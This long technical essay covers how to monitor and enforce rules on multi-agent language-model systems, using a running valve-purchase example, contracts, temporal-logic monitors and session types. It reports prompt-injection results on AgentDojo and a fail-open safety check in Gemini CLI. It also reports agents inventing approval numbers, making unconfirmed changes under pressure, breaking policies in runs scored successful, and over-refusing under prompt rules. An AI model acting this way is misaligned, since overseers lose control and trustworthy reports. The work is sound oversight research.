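Suppose the manufacturer's agents and their suppliers exchange 1,000,000 messages a year, and 100 of them break the approval rule. A classifier that reads the text catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages. It flags 95 violations and 9,999 legitimate messages, so someone has to review 10,094 messages to find the 95 violations. If a better classifier wrongly flagged only 0.01% of legitimate messages, there would be about 195 flags, about 100 of them false.

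An exact check on declared fields raises no false alarms in this example, because the rule is a condition on those fields. It misses 30 violations in which an agent entered false values, such as an approval number that nobody issued.

| | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Review time at two minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 1% false alarms | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
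| Classifier, 0.01% false alarms | 95 | about 100 | 49% | 6.5 hours |
| Exact field check | 70 | 0 | 100% | 2.3 hours |

On these invented figures, the classifiers catch 25 more violations than the field check, but that result rests on an assumption that favors them. A false approval number such as "A-2291" looks exactly like a real one, and "the boss has signed this off" gives a reader even less to check. If 30 of the violations depend on plausible falsehoods, a classifier that sees only the messages might also miss most of them. A monitor with access to the manufacturer's records could catch some by looking up each approval number.

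The false-alarm rate matters because violations are rare. The better classifier saves about 330 hours of review without catching any more violations. An overseer can't get the same saving by raising the first classifier's threshold, since that would normally lower the catch rate too. With about 105 false alarms for every real violation, reviewers will probably start approving flagged messages without reading them. A monitor that blocked automatically would hold up 9,999 legitimate messages a year. How close AI monitors come to the better figures is an empirical question. A company can also combine the two methods by blocking on the declared fields and using a classifier to flag suspicious remarks for a person to review.

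### Counting violations afterwards

If a year of orders is stored in typed fields, an auditor can count those over €5,000 that have no approval number, and the count will be exact if the fields are accurate. In a free-text log, a search for "approval" will miss approvals worded as "signed off" or "fine by me", and it will return messages that only complain about approval.

The auditor can run a classifier over the log, but the raw count of flags would then be about a hundred times too high. A standard correction subtracts the expected false alarms and divides by the difference between the two rates:

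$$\frac{10{,}094 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{0.95 - 0.01} = 100$$

That is the right answer, but it depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true rate is 1.1% and the auditor believes it is 1%, the classifier raises about 11,094 flags and the same formula gives about 1,164 violations, which is more than a thousand too many.

### How teams of agents fail

Misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of the failures classified in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Problems in the design of the system made up 44.2%, and poor verification of the work 23.5%. The researchers collected 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents, on tasks in coding, mathematics and general assistance. They derived 14 kinds of failure from close study of 150 records, and a language model then labelled the full collection. Human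 annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these categories to places where a check could go: each agent's task and role descriptions, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for deciding when the job is done. An interface contract applies most directly to the handoffs, and so to roughly a third of the failures. Postconditions might also catch some of the verification failures, because they define in advance what counts as finished.

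Not all of that third would disappear. Cemri and colleagues conclude that better communication protocols are often not enough to fix misalignment between agents, although they observe that unstructured text causes ambiguity and that declared parameters make formal checks possible. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that accidents can arise from interactions between components that each work as designed. For example, twenty factories could each send a valid, approved order for 400 valves in the same week. A check on each message would find nothing wrong, but the company would end up with 8,000 valves that it has no room for.

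The percentages come from teams of GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation models working on benchmark tasks. Newer models, or agents working for separate companies with conflicting interests, may fail in different proportions.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Failures are easier to trace when they produce an error message, but *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal, so somebody has to read the log to learn what happened.

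Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how difficult that reading is. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and the logs from those have at most ten steps. One system, Magentic-One, is a mature, hand-designed team of five agents, with logs of up to 130 steps. Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

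Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to a language model, GPT-4o, in three ways. It either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half of the log contained the error. The scores below are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
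|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step beat a random guess by less than three percentage points. On the longest logs, from 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero. When answers within five steps of the right one were accepted, the best score on the hand-designed system's logs rose to 43%, which would at least give an auditor a place to start reading. In aggregate, all three methods correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that made the most decisive errors. That helps a developer decide what to repair, but it doesn't help someone in a dispute over one order.

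Newer models have improved on this, though not enough to rely on. *ReCast* (2026) tested the step-at-a-time method with Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. The models named the right step in 11% to 32% of cases. Stronger models are available, and purpose-built methods do better than plain prompting. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows how a mistake spreads from step to step, and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When. But every method in that comparison was much less accurate at naming the step than at naming the agent. An agent may act dozens of times in a run, so a method can name the right agent and still pick the wrong action, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*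 (2026) points out.

These scores don't show how much a schema would help, because Zhang and colleagues varied the method, the model, the length of the log and whether the model knew the correct answer, but not the form of the messages. The difficulty may come largely from the length of the logs or from the tasks. A proper comparison would require running the same agents on the same tasks with typed messages and with free-text ones, then measuring how often auditors find the fault and how long they take. Rajagopal and colleagues would also measure coordination failures and ease of debugging for their own format.

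Some indirect evidence suggests that structure helps. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models often fail to interpret long, unstructured records reliably, so its method first turns each record into a graph. The graph links two steps only if a language model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The method then estimates how hypothetical corrections to steps near the suspected error would each change the outcome. On Who&When, this improved step accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods. But the graph is itself a model's inference, and it records causes, whereas a schema would record quantities and approvals. The method also uses the correct final answer, which an auditor may not have. *BLADE* (2026) withholds that answer in its tests, which is closer to an auditor's position.

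### Deciding who was at fault

Finding the error that caused a failure doesn't settle who should answer for it. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting that one action, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t$$

Here $C(\tau)$ is the set of decisive errors in the run $\tau$, each consisting of an agent $i$ and a time $t$. In the valve order, the buying agent could have prevented the unapproved purchase by naming the limit it meant, and the supplier's agent could have prevented it by asking. The formula assigns the fault to the buying agent because that agent wrote first. This convention is sensible for a developer deciding where to begin repairs. The manufacturer could fairly object that the supplier's agent had the last chance to prevent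 the mistake.

Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some failures in Who&When Pro, a successor to the original dataset, have more than one acceptable attribution. In *MAESTRO*, several AI judges given the same inputs and definitions of failure could still disagree about the cause. For one system *BLADE* examined, in which agents debate in rounds, the annotations identify an agent and a round but not an exact step.

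With a contract, fault depends instead on which party failed to do what it agreed to do. Suppose the contract requires the buyer to cite an approval for any order above €5,000 and requires the supplier to refuse such orders without one. If the buying agent leaves out the approval and the supplier ships anyway, each has broken a duty that an auditor can identify. The two companies can agree in advance on how to share the cost in such cases. Contract theory has a formal rule, called blame, for assigning breaches.

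The standard is only as fair as the contract, and a large supplier might write one that puts every duty on its customers. If the contract requires only a filled-in field and the buying agent invents "A-2291", the supplier is not at fault, and the manufacturer has to find out for itself how its agent came to make up an approval.

### Noticing that the interface has changed

Suppose the supplier starts taking orders by the box and renames the `quantity` field `boxes`. If its schema requires the new field and rejects unknown fields, the buying agent's old calls fail immediately. A program that compares today's schema with yesterday's could warn the overseer even earlier. If the agents use free text instead, the buying agent can send the same "double it" as last month, and the supplier's agent may ship 400 boxes without either side seeing an error.

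A typed interface does not signal every change in meaning. If the supplier keeps the name `quantity` but starts counting in boxes, every old message still passes validation. Even when a call is rejected, a person may not see the rejection if the agent corrects the call and retries.

With free text, the interface can change without anyone editing a description of it. For example, the supplier might move its agent to a newer language model that interprets "the usual limit" differently. To detect such changes, the manufacturer could send the same fifty test orders every night and check whether the agent would still book the same things. But it would need a test system from the supplier, and it would miss any change that didn't affect those fifty orders.

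## What does design by contract offer, and does it work for language-model agents?

When one program passes a value to another, design by contract makes exactly one of them responsible for each condition, and decides which in advance. Bertrand Meyer built this method into the programming language Eiffel. Textbooks often advised programmers to check everything on both sides, but Meyer (1992) objected in *Applying "Design by Contract"* that redundant checks add code, which brings more bugs, which then seem to call for more checks.

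Meyer's everyday example is a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package weighs 6 kilograms. Under what Meyer calls the No Hidden Clauses rule, a client who has met the listed conditions owes the courier nothing more. "The usual limit" in the free-text valve order is a hidden clause, because the supplier's agent has to obey it without having seen it.

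### A contract for the valve order

Preconditions and postconditions cover a single request. Meyer adds the invariant, a property that must hold before and after every operation on the same object, although an operation may break it temporarily while it runs. Here is the valve order with all three, in a notation close to Eiffel's:

```
place_order (item, quantity, unit_price, currency, approval_number)
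    require
        quantity > 0
        currency = "EUR"
        approved (approval_number, item, quantity, unit_price)
            or unapproved_today + quantity * unit_price <= 5000
    ensure
        shipped (item, quantity, unit_price) or failure_notice_sent

invariant    -- for the manufacturer's account, whatever the operation
    unapproved_today <= 5000
```

The function `approved` looks up the number in the manufacturer's records and compares the terms. Meyer allows functions in contracts but warns that they must not change anything, because a check with side effects could cause the faults it is meant to detect.

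The invariant overlaps with the precondition, but it also covers operations that nobody had in mind when they wrote `place_order`. Suppose the supplier later adds a `change_order` operation. The buying agent orders 200 valves for €2,800, which needs no approval, and then changes the quantity to 400. The precondition on `place_order` can't catch this, but the invariant does, because the day's unapproved total would rise to €5,600.

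Meyer also has a rule for subcontracting, which suits agents that pass work on. A subcontractor may loosen the original contract's requirements or strengthen its promises, but not the reverse. If the supplier's agent hands orders to a warehouse agent that takes only multiples of ten, an order for 405 valves can satisfy the contract the buyer read and still fail. Eiffel enforces the rule by joining a subcontractor's new precondition to the old one with "or", and its new postcondition to the old one with "and". A2A has nothing comparable, so the manufacturer has to trust the supplier to compare the two contracts.

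Meyer left open a problem that particularly affects trading agents. In a program that does one thing at a time, a caller can test a precondition and then rely on it. When several programs run at once, the condition may change between the test and the call. The buying agent might confirm that the supplier has 400 valves in stock, but another customer could take 300 of them before the order arrives. The precondition would then no longer hold, even though the agent had checked it, and it isn't obvious who would be responsible.

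### Blame

If a precondition fails, Meyer attributes the bug to the caller. If the precondition held but the postcondition fails, he attributes it to the supplier. In 2002, Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen called this assignment of fault "blame" and extended it to cases where one program gives another a function to call later, which reverses the roles. For example, if the manufacturer gives the supplier a function for looking up approvals, the supplier becomes the caller and is responsible for what it sends to that function.

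An investigator could apply the rule to the valve contract like this:

| What happened | Precondition | Postcondition | Who broke the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered 400 valves without approval | Failed | Not owed | Buyer |
| The agent ordered 400 with approval; 350 arrived and no notice | Held | Failed | Supplier |
| The agent ordered 400 with approval; 400 arrived, but the factory needed 40 | Held | Held | Nobody |

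An investigator can fill in each row from the order, the approval record and the delivery note, without reading the agents' conversation. By contrast, the experts who traced faults through free-text logs for Zhang and colleagues took about 27 minutes per failure. The last row points the investigator to whoever approved the purchase rather than to either agent.

Blame falls on the party that broke the contract, but the problem may have started elsewhere. For example, a buying agent may omit an approval number because the email it was working from never mentioned one.

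### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996, at a cost of roughly $500 million. There is a well-known dispute over whether a written contract would have prevented the disaster.

Ariane 5's guidance system reused software from Ariane 4. One routine converted the horizontal bias, a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed, from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, the number grew too large, and the conversion failed. No code handled the error, so the guidance computers shut down. The calculation no longer had any purpose by then, but engineers had let it run after lift-off because restarting it after a late hold in the countdown could once have taken hours.

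The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload under 80%. Their analysis showed that the horizontal bias could not overflow, which was true for Ariane 4.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the failure a "reuse specification error". The limit on the horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They would have written it at the top of the routine as a precondition:

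```
require
    horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They thought this would "probably" have avoided the crash. Testing might have caught the error, though they conceded that the engineers would probably have switched the checks off in flight to save computing time. Their main argument was that, in a project with so much quality control, human reviewers would have compared every call with its precondition and seen that Ariane 5 broke this one.

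Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, replied that several things would have had to go right. Someone would have had to correctly write down a condition that the team considered improbable. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to read the code and pay proper attention to that condition among many others.

Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It checks an integer, but the software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, before this check would have run. It also sets no lower bound, so it would accept −40,000, which 16 bits can't hold. Two experts in the method got a one-line contract wrong even though they had the accident report, which suggests that contracts are easy to get wrong. However, the line was only an illustration in a short article, and a real team would have tested it.

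Garlington's most damaging point is that the specification for the guidance system deliberately left out Ariane 5's flight profile. Even with a perfect precondition, a reviewer at the company that built the system would have had no figures to compare it with. Garlington thought a realistic test of the complete system would have exposed the fault without any contract.

Jézéquel answered that the article had been "much less ambitious" than Garlington supposed, and Meyer wrote in a newsgroup in 2000 that it was never meant to argue that Eiffel by itself would have avoided the bug. This leaves the more modest claim that a precondition puts an assumption where a reviewer can find it. The reviewer also needs the facts to check it against. In the valve order, an auditor who can read the contract but not the approval records is in much the same position as the reviewer without the flight profile.

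### Why the checks have to stay on

Meyer treats every broken contract as a bug that a programmer can find and repair. Once programmers trust a library, they may stop monitoring its postconditions. A language model, however, can meet a postcondition 99 times and break it the hundredth, even if no one has changed the code. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) traces this kind of difficulty to agents working out what to do while they run, whereas ordinary programs follow steps written beforehand. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a guarantee about a model's reply holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

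Agents therefore lose one benefit Meyer wanted from contracts, which was avoiding duplicate checks. The manufacturer's system should check for an approval before sending each order, however reliable the buying agent has been. The supplier may reasonably check again, because it cannot inspect the manufacturer's software. Meyer's ban on duplicate checks made sense for code whose behaviour programmers could establish once.

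### Turning one rule into a monitor

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built ContrAgent, which turns written rules into monitors for an agent's tool calls. One of their examples requires approval before a refund. A valve rule of the same form is "No order above €5,000 until someone has approved it." It goes through these steps:

1. A language model turns the sentence into a formula with placeholders. The formula uses temporal logic, which adds operators such as "until" ($U$) and "always" ($G$) to ordinary logic:

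$$(\neg\,\text{large}\;U\;\text{approved})\;\lor\;G\,\neg\,\text{large}$$

2. An ordinary program replaces each placeholder with tests from a fixed list. "Large" becomes "the agent calls `place_order` with a total above 5,000". "Approved" becomes "the approval tool has returned the word *granted*".

3. The system translates the formula back into ordinary language, and a person reviews it.

4. A standard procedure converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another as events arrive.

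5. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor runs the tests and moves the automaton. If it reaches "violated", the monitor blocks the call before the tool runs and sends the agent a short explanation. A contract can instead redirect the call or refer it to a person.

The formula means that there is no large order until an approval arrives, or no large order at all. It needs the second half because "until" requires the approval to arrive eventually, so without it a day of small orders would count as a violation. The automaton is small:

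| Current state | After a large order | After an approval | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Violated | Approved | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The table also shows a mistake in the formula. The original sentence was about approving "it", the particular order, but in the formula any approval moves the automaton to "approved" for the rest of the session. Once the purchasing manager has approved €5,600 of valves, the agent can order €50,000 of pumps. Translated back, the formula would read something like "No large order before an approval", and a busy reviewer could easily miss the difference.

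Each ContrAgent contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as that the approval service returns valid answers, and a guarantee about the agent itself. When a contract fails, the report identifies the action and shows whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, which helps an investigator judge what was responsible. The system also handles duties with no deadline, such as "send a confirmation after each order". No monitor can enforce these by blocking actions, so the system keeps the duty pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

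### How ContrAgent performed

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Written procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks per field, they compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
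|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Putting the procedure in the prompt was almost as safe as using contracts, but it made the agent refuse many tasks it should have completed. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, although it completed only 68% of permitted ones. An overseer who can't control which model an agent runs on would value that consistent blocking.

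SOPBench supplies its procedures as trees of conditions, so much of the translation work was already done. The contracts also look less complete on other data, catching about 75% of the violations when Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from 23 models. The researchers attribute most of the missed violations to rules the contracts didn't cover, since perfect information about the most influential event raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points.

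A further test used AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in emails, search results and other material that an agent reads. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, ContrAgent cut successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. A filter that uses a language model cut successful attacks further, to 6.8%, with the same task completion, but it took about half a second per call, compared with ContrAgent's 0.16 milliseconds. ContrAgent reached 0.79% with contracts learned from the same attacks it was tested on, so that figure doesn't show how well it would block new ones. Most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call. For example, an injected instruction might only change what the agent told the user.

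Contracts can also be used to check finished work. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, ContrAgent scored 91.8% on F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. GPT-4o scored 74.4% when used as a judge. AgentAuditor, which pairs a newer model with a memory of past cases, scored higher than both.

The result most relevant to auditors comes from τ²-bench, which scores customer-service agents by the final state of a database. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 of its policy rules and found many violations in runs that the benchmark counts as successful. An overseer who checked only the outcome would miss these violations. Some were trivial, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Others were more serious. In the telecom tasks, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs.

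### Budgets and required outputs

Other researchers have used much narrower contracts. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, start from a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, a time limit, success criteria, and conditions for stopping. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget, so that the budgets it gives out never add up to more than it has:

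$$\sum_i R_i \le R_{\text{parent}}$$

A program outside the agents adds up their use after each action and halts any agent that exceeds its limit.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. Each pair had 50,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and three rounds of revision with a contract, and unlimited tokens and six rounds without one. Average use was 34,606 tokens without a contract and 3,461 with one. The standard deviation also fell, from about 73,000 to about 3,200, so a few runs with very high use probably account for much of the reduction. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be chance with so few problems. Since the average run with a contract used 7% of its token budget, the cap on rounds and the budget reminders in the prompts probably reduced use more than the token limit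 did.

In another experiment, three agents researched and wrote reports on 50 topics. The budgets handed out never exceeded the total, but one agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can count the tokens used by a model call only after the call returns. Orders for valves are easier to control because the total is known before the order goes out.

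Two smaller experiments tested other contract terms. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, quality thresholds and round limits cut token use by 23% at similar quality. On 50 logic puzzles, contracts that allowed more reasoning raised the success rate from 70% to 86%.

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, come closest to contracts between agents. Their protocol, SEMAP, runs on A2A and defines a contract as a role's name, the inputs it requires and the outputs it must produce:

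$$C = (\text{name}, \mathcal{I}_C, \mathcal{O}_C)$$

For the valves, this might be "supplier", with an order as the input and a delivery notice as the output. Mao and colleagues call the inputs preconditions and the outputs postconditions, but listing an order as a required input can't express the €5,000 rule.

They compared SEMAP with a baseline built on MetaGPT, an existing framework for teams of agents. Another model, GPT-4o, counted failures using the categories from Cemri and colleagues:

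| Task | GPT-4.1 nano | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 256 → 92 | 112 → 34 |
| Building complete programs | 103 → 90 | 67 → 29 |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ | 78 → 56 | 48 → 44 |
| Finding security flaws in Python | 38 → 20 | 55 → 46 |

The number of failures fell in every case, sometimes sharply. But besides contracts, SEMAP introduced structured messages and a fixed sequence of stages with a check at each, and Mao and colleagues leave testing the three changes separately to future work. The contracts may therefore account for most of the improvement or very little of it. GPT-4o also counted the failures by reading the logs, and an AI judge might find fewer faults in tidier logs even if the work was no better.

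### What developers' own checks leave out

Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. One AI agent described the purpose of each call without mentioning how the code worked. Another, which never saw the code, derived the conditions the call ought to meet. A third listed the conditions the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists.

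In 82% of these places, the code made some check both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every expected condition. The systems did not fully meet 63% of the conditions, though in most of these failures the code checked some cases and missed others. Postconditions had the highest failure rate, at 72%. Programs often check that a reply has the right format without checking whether the action in it is allowed.

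An optional safety check in Gemini CLI, a coding agent, shows how this happens. The check asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy, but allows the call if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. A valve order would have the same problem if the monitor treated a missing reply from the approvals system as approval. In other cases, the program states a condition in the prompt but doesn't check that the model met it. Weng and colleagues found 268 conditions on the form of a reply, such as a maximum number of items in a list, that appeared only in the prompt although ordinary code could have checked them.

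The researchers ruled out 1,407 of the 1,697 gaps as security problems because, for example, the program never used the value or another check caught it. They grouped the most relevant of the remaining gaps into 60 possible failures and triggered 38. They then wrote patches that enforced the missing conditions, which stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and fully closed the gap in 23. Several of the other 15 needed a judgement about meaning that a simple check can't make.

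These patches are good evidence that enforcing a condition in code works, at least against known failures. The contracts here govern how a program uses a model, not exchanges between two companies' agents. But 71% of the model outputs went only to programs or other models, in chains of up to twelve steps, so the same weaknesses probably affect delegated work.

### Who wrote the contracts, and what did the tests measure?

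| Study | Who wrote the contracts | Errors in translating from ordinary language | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | A language model, with inspection by people | Not reported | Tasks completed, violations caught, speed |
| Weng and colleagues | AI agents, with review by three of the researchers | Reviewers flagged 48 of more than 500 descriptions as too close to the code | Missing conditions, attacks, patches |
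| Ye and Tan | The researchers | Little to translate, since most terms were numbers | Tokens, success rates, quality |
| Mao and colleagues | The researchers | Not reported | Failures counted by an AI judge |

None of the four studies measured how well people supervised the agents. Xiao and colleagues included a way to refer blocked calls to a person but didn't test whether people then made good decisions. Ye and Tan left to future work contracts that specify when a person must approve something. Weng and colleagues found that 73% of the model outputs that could steer a program never reached a person, but they didn't show whether a contract would help.

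The reviewers in the study of call sites made 17,428 judgements and usually agreed, including on whether the expected conditions were right. They also designed the study, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have chosen slightly different conditions. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three creators work, so a test by outsiders would be useful.

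The missing translation figures would be fairly easy to collect. The people who inspected ContrAgent's contracts were already overseeing the agents, in the sense that they set the agents' rules. Xiao and colleagues could have planted faulty formulas, such as the one that lets a single approval cover every later order, among the correct ones and counted how many the inspectors caught.

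## What can a type check guarantee, and where does it stop?

ContrAgent's monitors stop a mistake while it is happening, but a type checker can rule out some mistakes before the program runs. It works out from the program's text what kind of value each expression can produce, and rejects the program if any step might receive the wrong kind. Suppose the supplier's software multiplies `quantity` by `unit_price`, and some other line can set `quantity` to the text "four hundred". A type checker finds this fault without any orders, whereas a tester has to try an order that reaches that line.

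A type system is sound if its promise holds for every program it accepts. Robin Milner's slogan from 1978 was that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The usual proof has two parts. Write $\vdash e : T$ for "the checker gives program $e$ the type $T$", and $e \to e'$ for one step of running it:

- Preservation: if $\vdash e : T$ and $e \to e'$, then $\vdash e' : T$.
- Progress: if $\vdash e : T$, then either $e$ is a finished value or there is some $e'$ with $e \to e'$.

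Preservation means that a well-typed program keeps its type after each step. Progress means that a well-typed program is not stuck, for example on trying to multiply a word by a price. Together they guarantee that the program never gets stuck, however long it runs.

A type check rules out only the errors that the types describe. A well-typed program can still order 4,000 valves instead of 400. Type checkers also reject some harmless programs, because no algorithm can always predict which lines a program will reach.

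### When one party is a language model

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) points out that type systems for conversations assume every party is a program that a checker can analyse, and a language model isn't one. A checker could establish only that the model takes in text and gives out text.

The surrounding software can still check each reply when it arrives. This is a weaker guarantee, because the error can still happen but can't get past the check, and somebody has to decide whether a failed check leads to a retry, a refusal or a call to a person. Developers can restore some of the stronger guarantee with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing any token that would break the schema. But Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) note in *The Structured Output Benchmark* that this secures only the form of a reply, and they cite research in which the constraint made the content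 worse.

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) treat every model call, tool call and human decision as a sealed box with known input and output types. This lets them prove properties of the messages that pass between the boxes, but not that the answer a box produces is correct.

### The valve order as a session type

Unlike a schema, which describes one message, a session type describes a whole conversation. Kohei Honda proposed types for two-party conversations in 1993 and developed them with Vasco Vasconcelos and Makoto Kubo in 1998. In 2008, Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone extended them to any number of parties. In their version, a developer writes one global protocol, and an algorithm "projects" it, deriving the part each participant must follow.

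Here is the valve order as a global protocol. "Approvals" is the manufacturer's system through which the purchasing manager answers requests.

```
Supplier -> Buyer : quote(quantity: integer, unit_price: number)
Buyer chooses
  small:
    Buyer -> Approvals : notify
    Buyer -> Supplier  : smallOrder
  large:
    Buyer -> Approvals : request(quantity: integer, unit_price: number)
    Approvals chooses
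      yes:
        Approvals -> Buyer : approve(number: text)
        Buyer -> Supplier  : largeOrder(number: text)
      no:
        Approvals -> Buyer : refuse
        Buyer -> Supplier  : cancel
```

In the usual notation, `!` means send, `?` means receive, $\oplus$ is a choice the participant makes, and $\&$ is a choice that another participant makes for it. The buying agent's part of the protocol is:

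$$?\text{quote}.\;\oplus\begin{cases}!\text{notify}.\;!\text{smallOrder}\\[4pt] !\text{request}.\;\&\begin{cases}?\text{approve}.\;!\text{largeOrder}\\ ?\text{refuse}.\;!\text{cancel}\end{cases}\end{cases}$$

After the buying agent sends `request`, it can't send anything else until an answer arrives, so a program that sends `largeOrder` straight after `request` fails the type check. After a refusal, the agent can only send `cancel`. Unlike the temporal-logic rule, the type also limits each approval to a single order, because the conversation ends after that order.

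Projection needs the `notify` message, even though it looks unnecessary. Without it, the approvals system could not tell which branch the buyer had chosen, and on the small branch it would wait for a request that never comes. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) defines projection as a partial function, so some protocols have no projection. The standard method would reject this protocol without `notify`, and the developer would learn of the flaw before any agent ran. Bollig and colleagues avoid such rejections by adding the missing control messages automatically. The `notify` message also gives the manufacturer a record of every small order.

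### The €5,000 test

Nothing in this protocol stops the buying agent from choosing `small` for 400 valves at €14. The checker knows that the quantity is an integer and the price is a number, and that is equally true of an order for ten valves. To connect the branch with the amount, the types have to depend on values. If $q$ and $p$ are the quantity and price in the quote, the rule for the small branch is

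$$\text{smallOrder is permitted only if } q \times p \le 5000.$$

Types with conditions like this are called refinement types. Bollig and colleagues mention an extension that adds them to Scribble, a protocol language based on multiparty session types. Refinement types make checking in advance much harder, because the checker has to prove the inequality for every quantity and price the program might handle, and no algorithm can answer all such questions about products of unknown whole numbers.

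This difficulty mostly disappears when a language model is in the conversation, because the check happens at run time, when the values are known. In Sikaroudi's library, also called Concordat, the value a tool returns can determine which state the conversation enters next, so a function that multiplies quantity by price could put the order on the large branch. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), goes further by letting rules refer to earlier tool outputs and to stored data, such as the manufacturer's approval records. It assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime.

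Two orders of €2,800 would still pass the type check as two correct small conversations. To catch them, the manufacturer needs its running total as well as the protocol.

### Protocols tested on language-model agents

Concordat enforces a protocol by offering the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. A refund agent, for example, must verify the customer, propose an amount and wait for a person to decide. The model can request that decision but can't make it. Concordat also does one check before the agent runs. If a developer writes a variant of the agent that could reach "refunded" without completing the required steps, the library rejects it as soon as it is defined and lists the skipped steps.

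Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline tasks in which the agent had to obtain an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. A simulated customer resisted the agent's first request with replies such as "just do it and stop asking".

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 |
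| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 |

The zero violation counts were guaranteed, because the gate and the violation count use the same test for "yes". The standard agents' results are more informative. They had the rule in their prompts, and with cooperative customers the Haiku agent followed it in all 50 tasks. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with violations, because the booking ended up as expected. The differences in runs passed could be due to chance.

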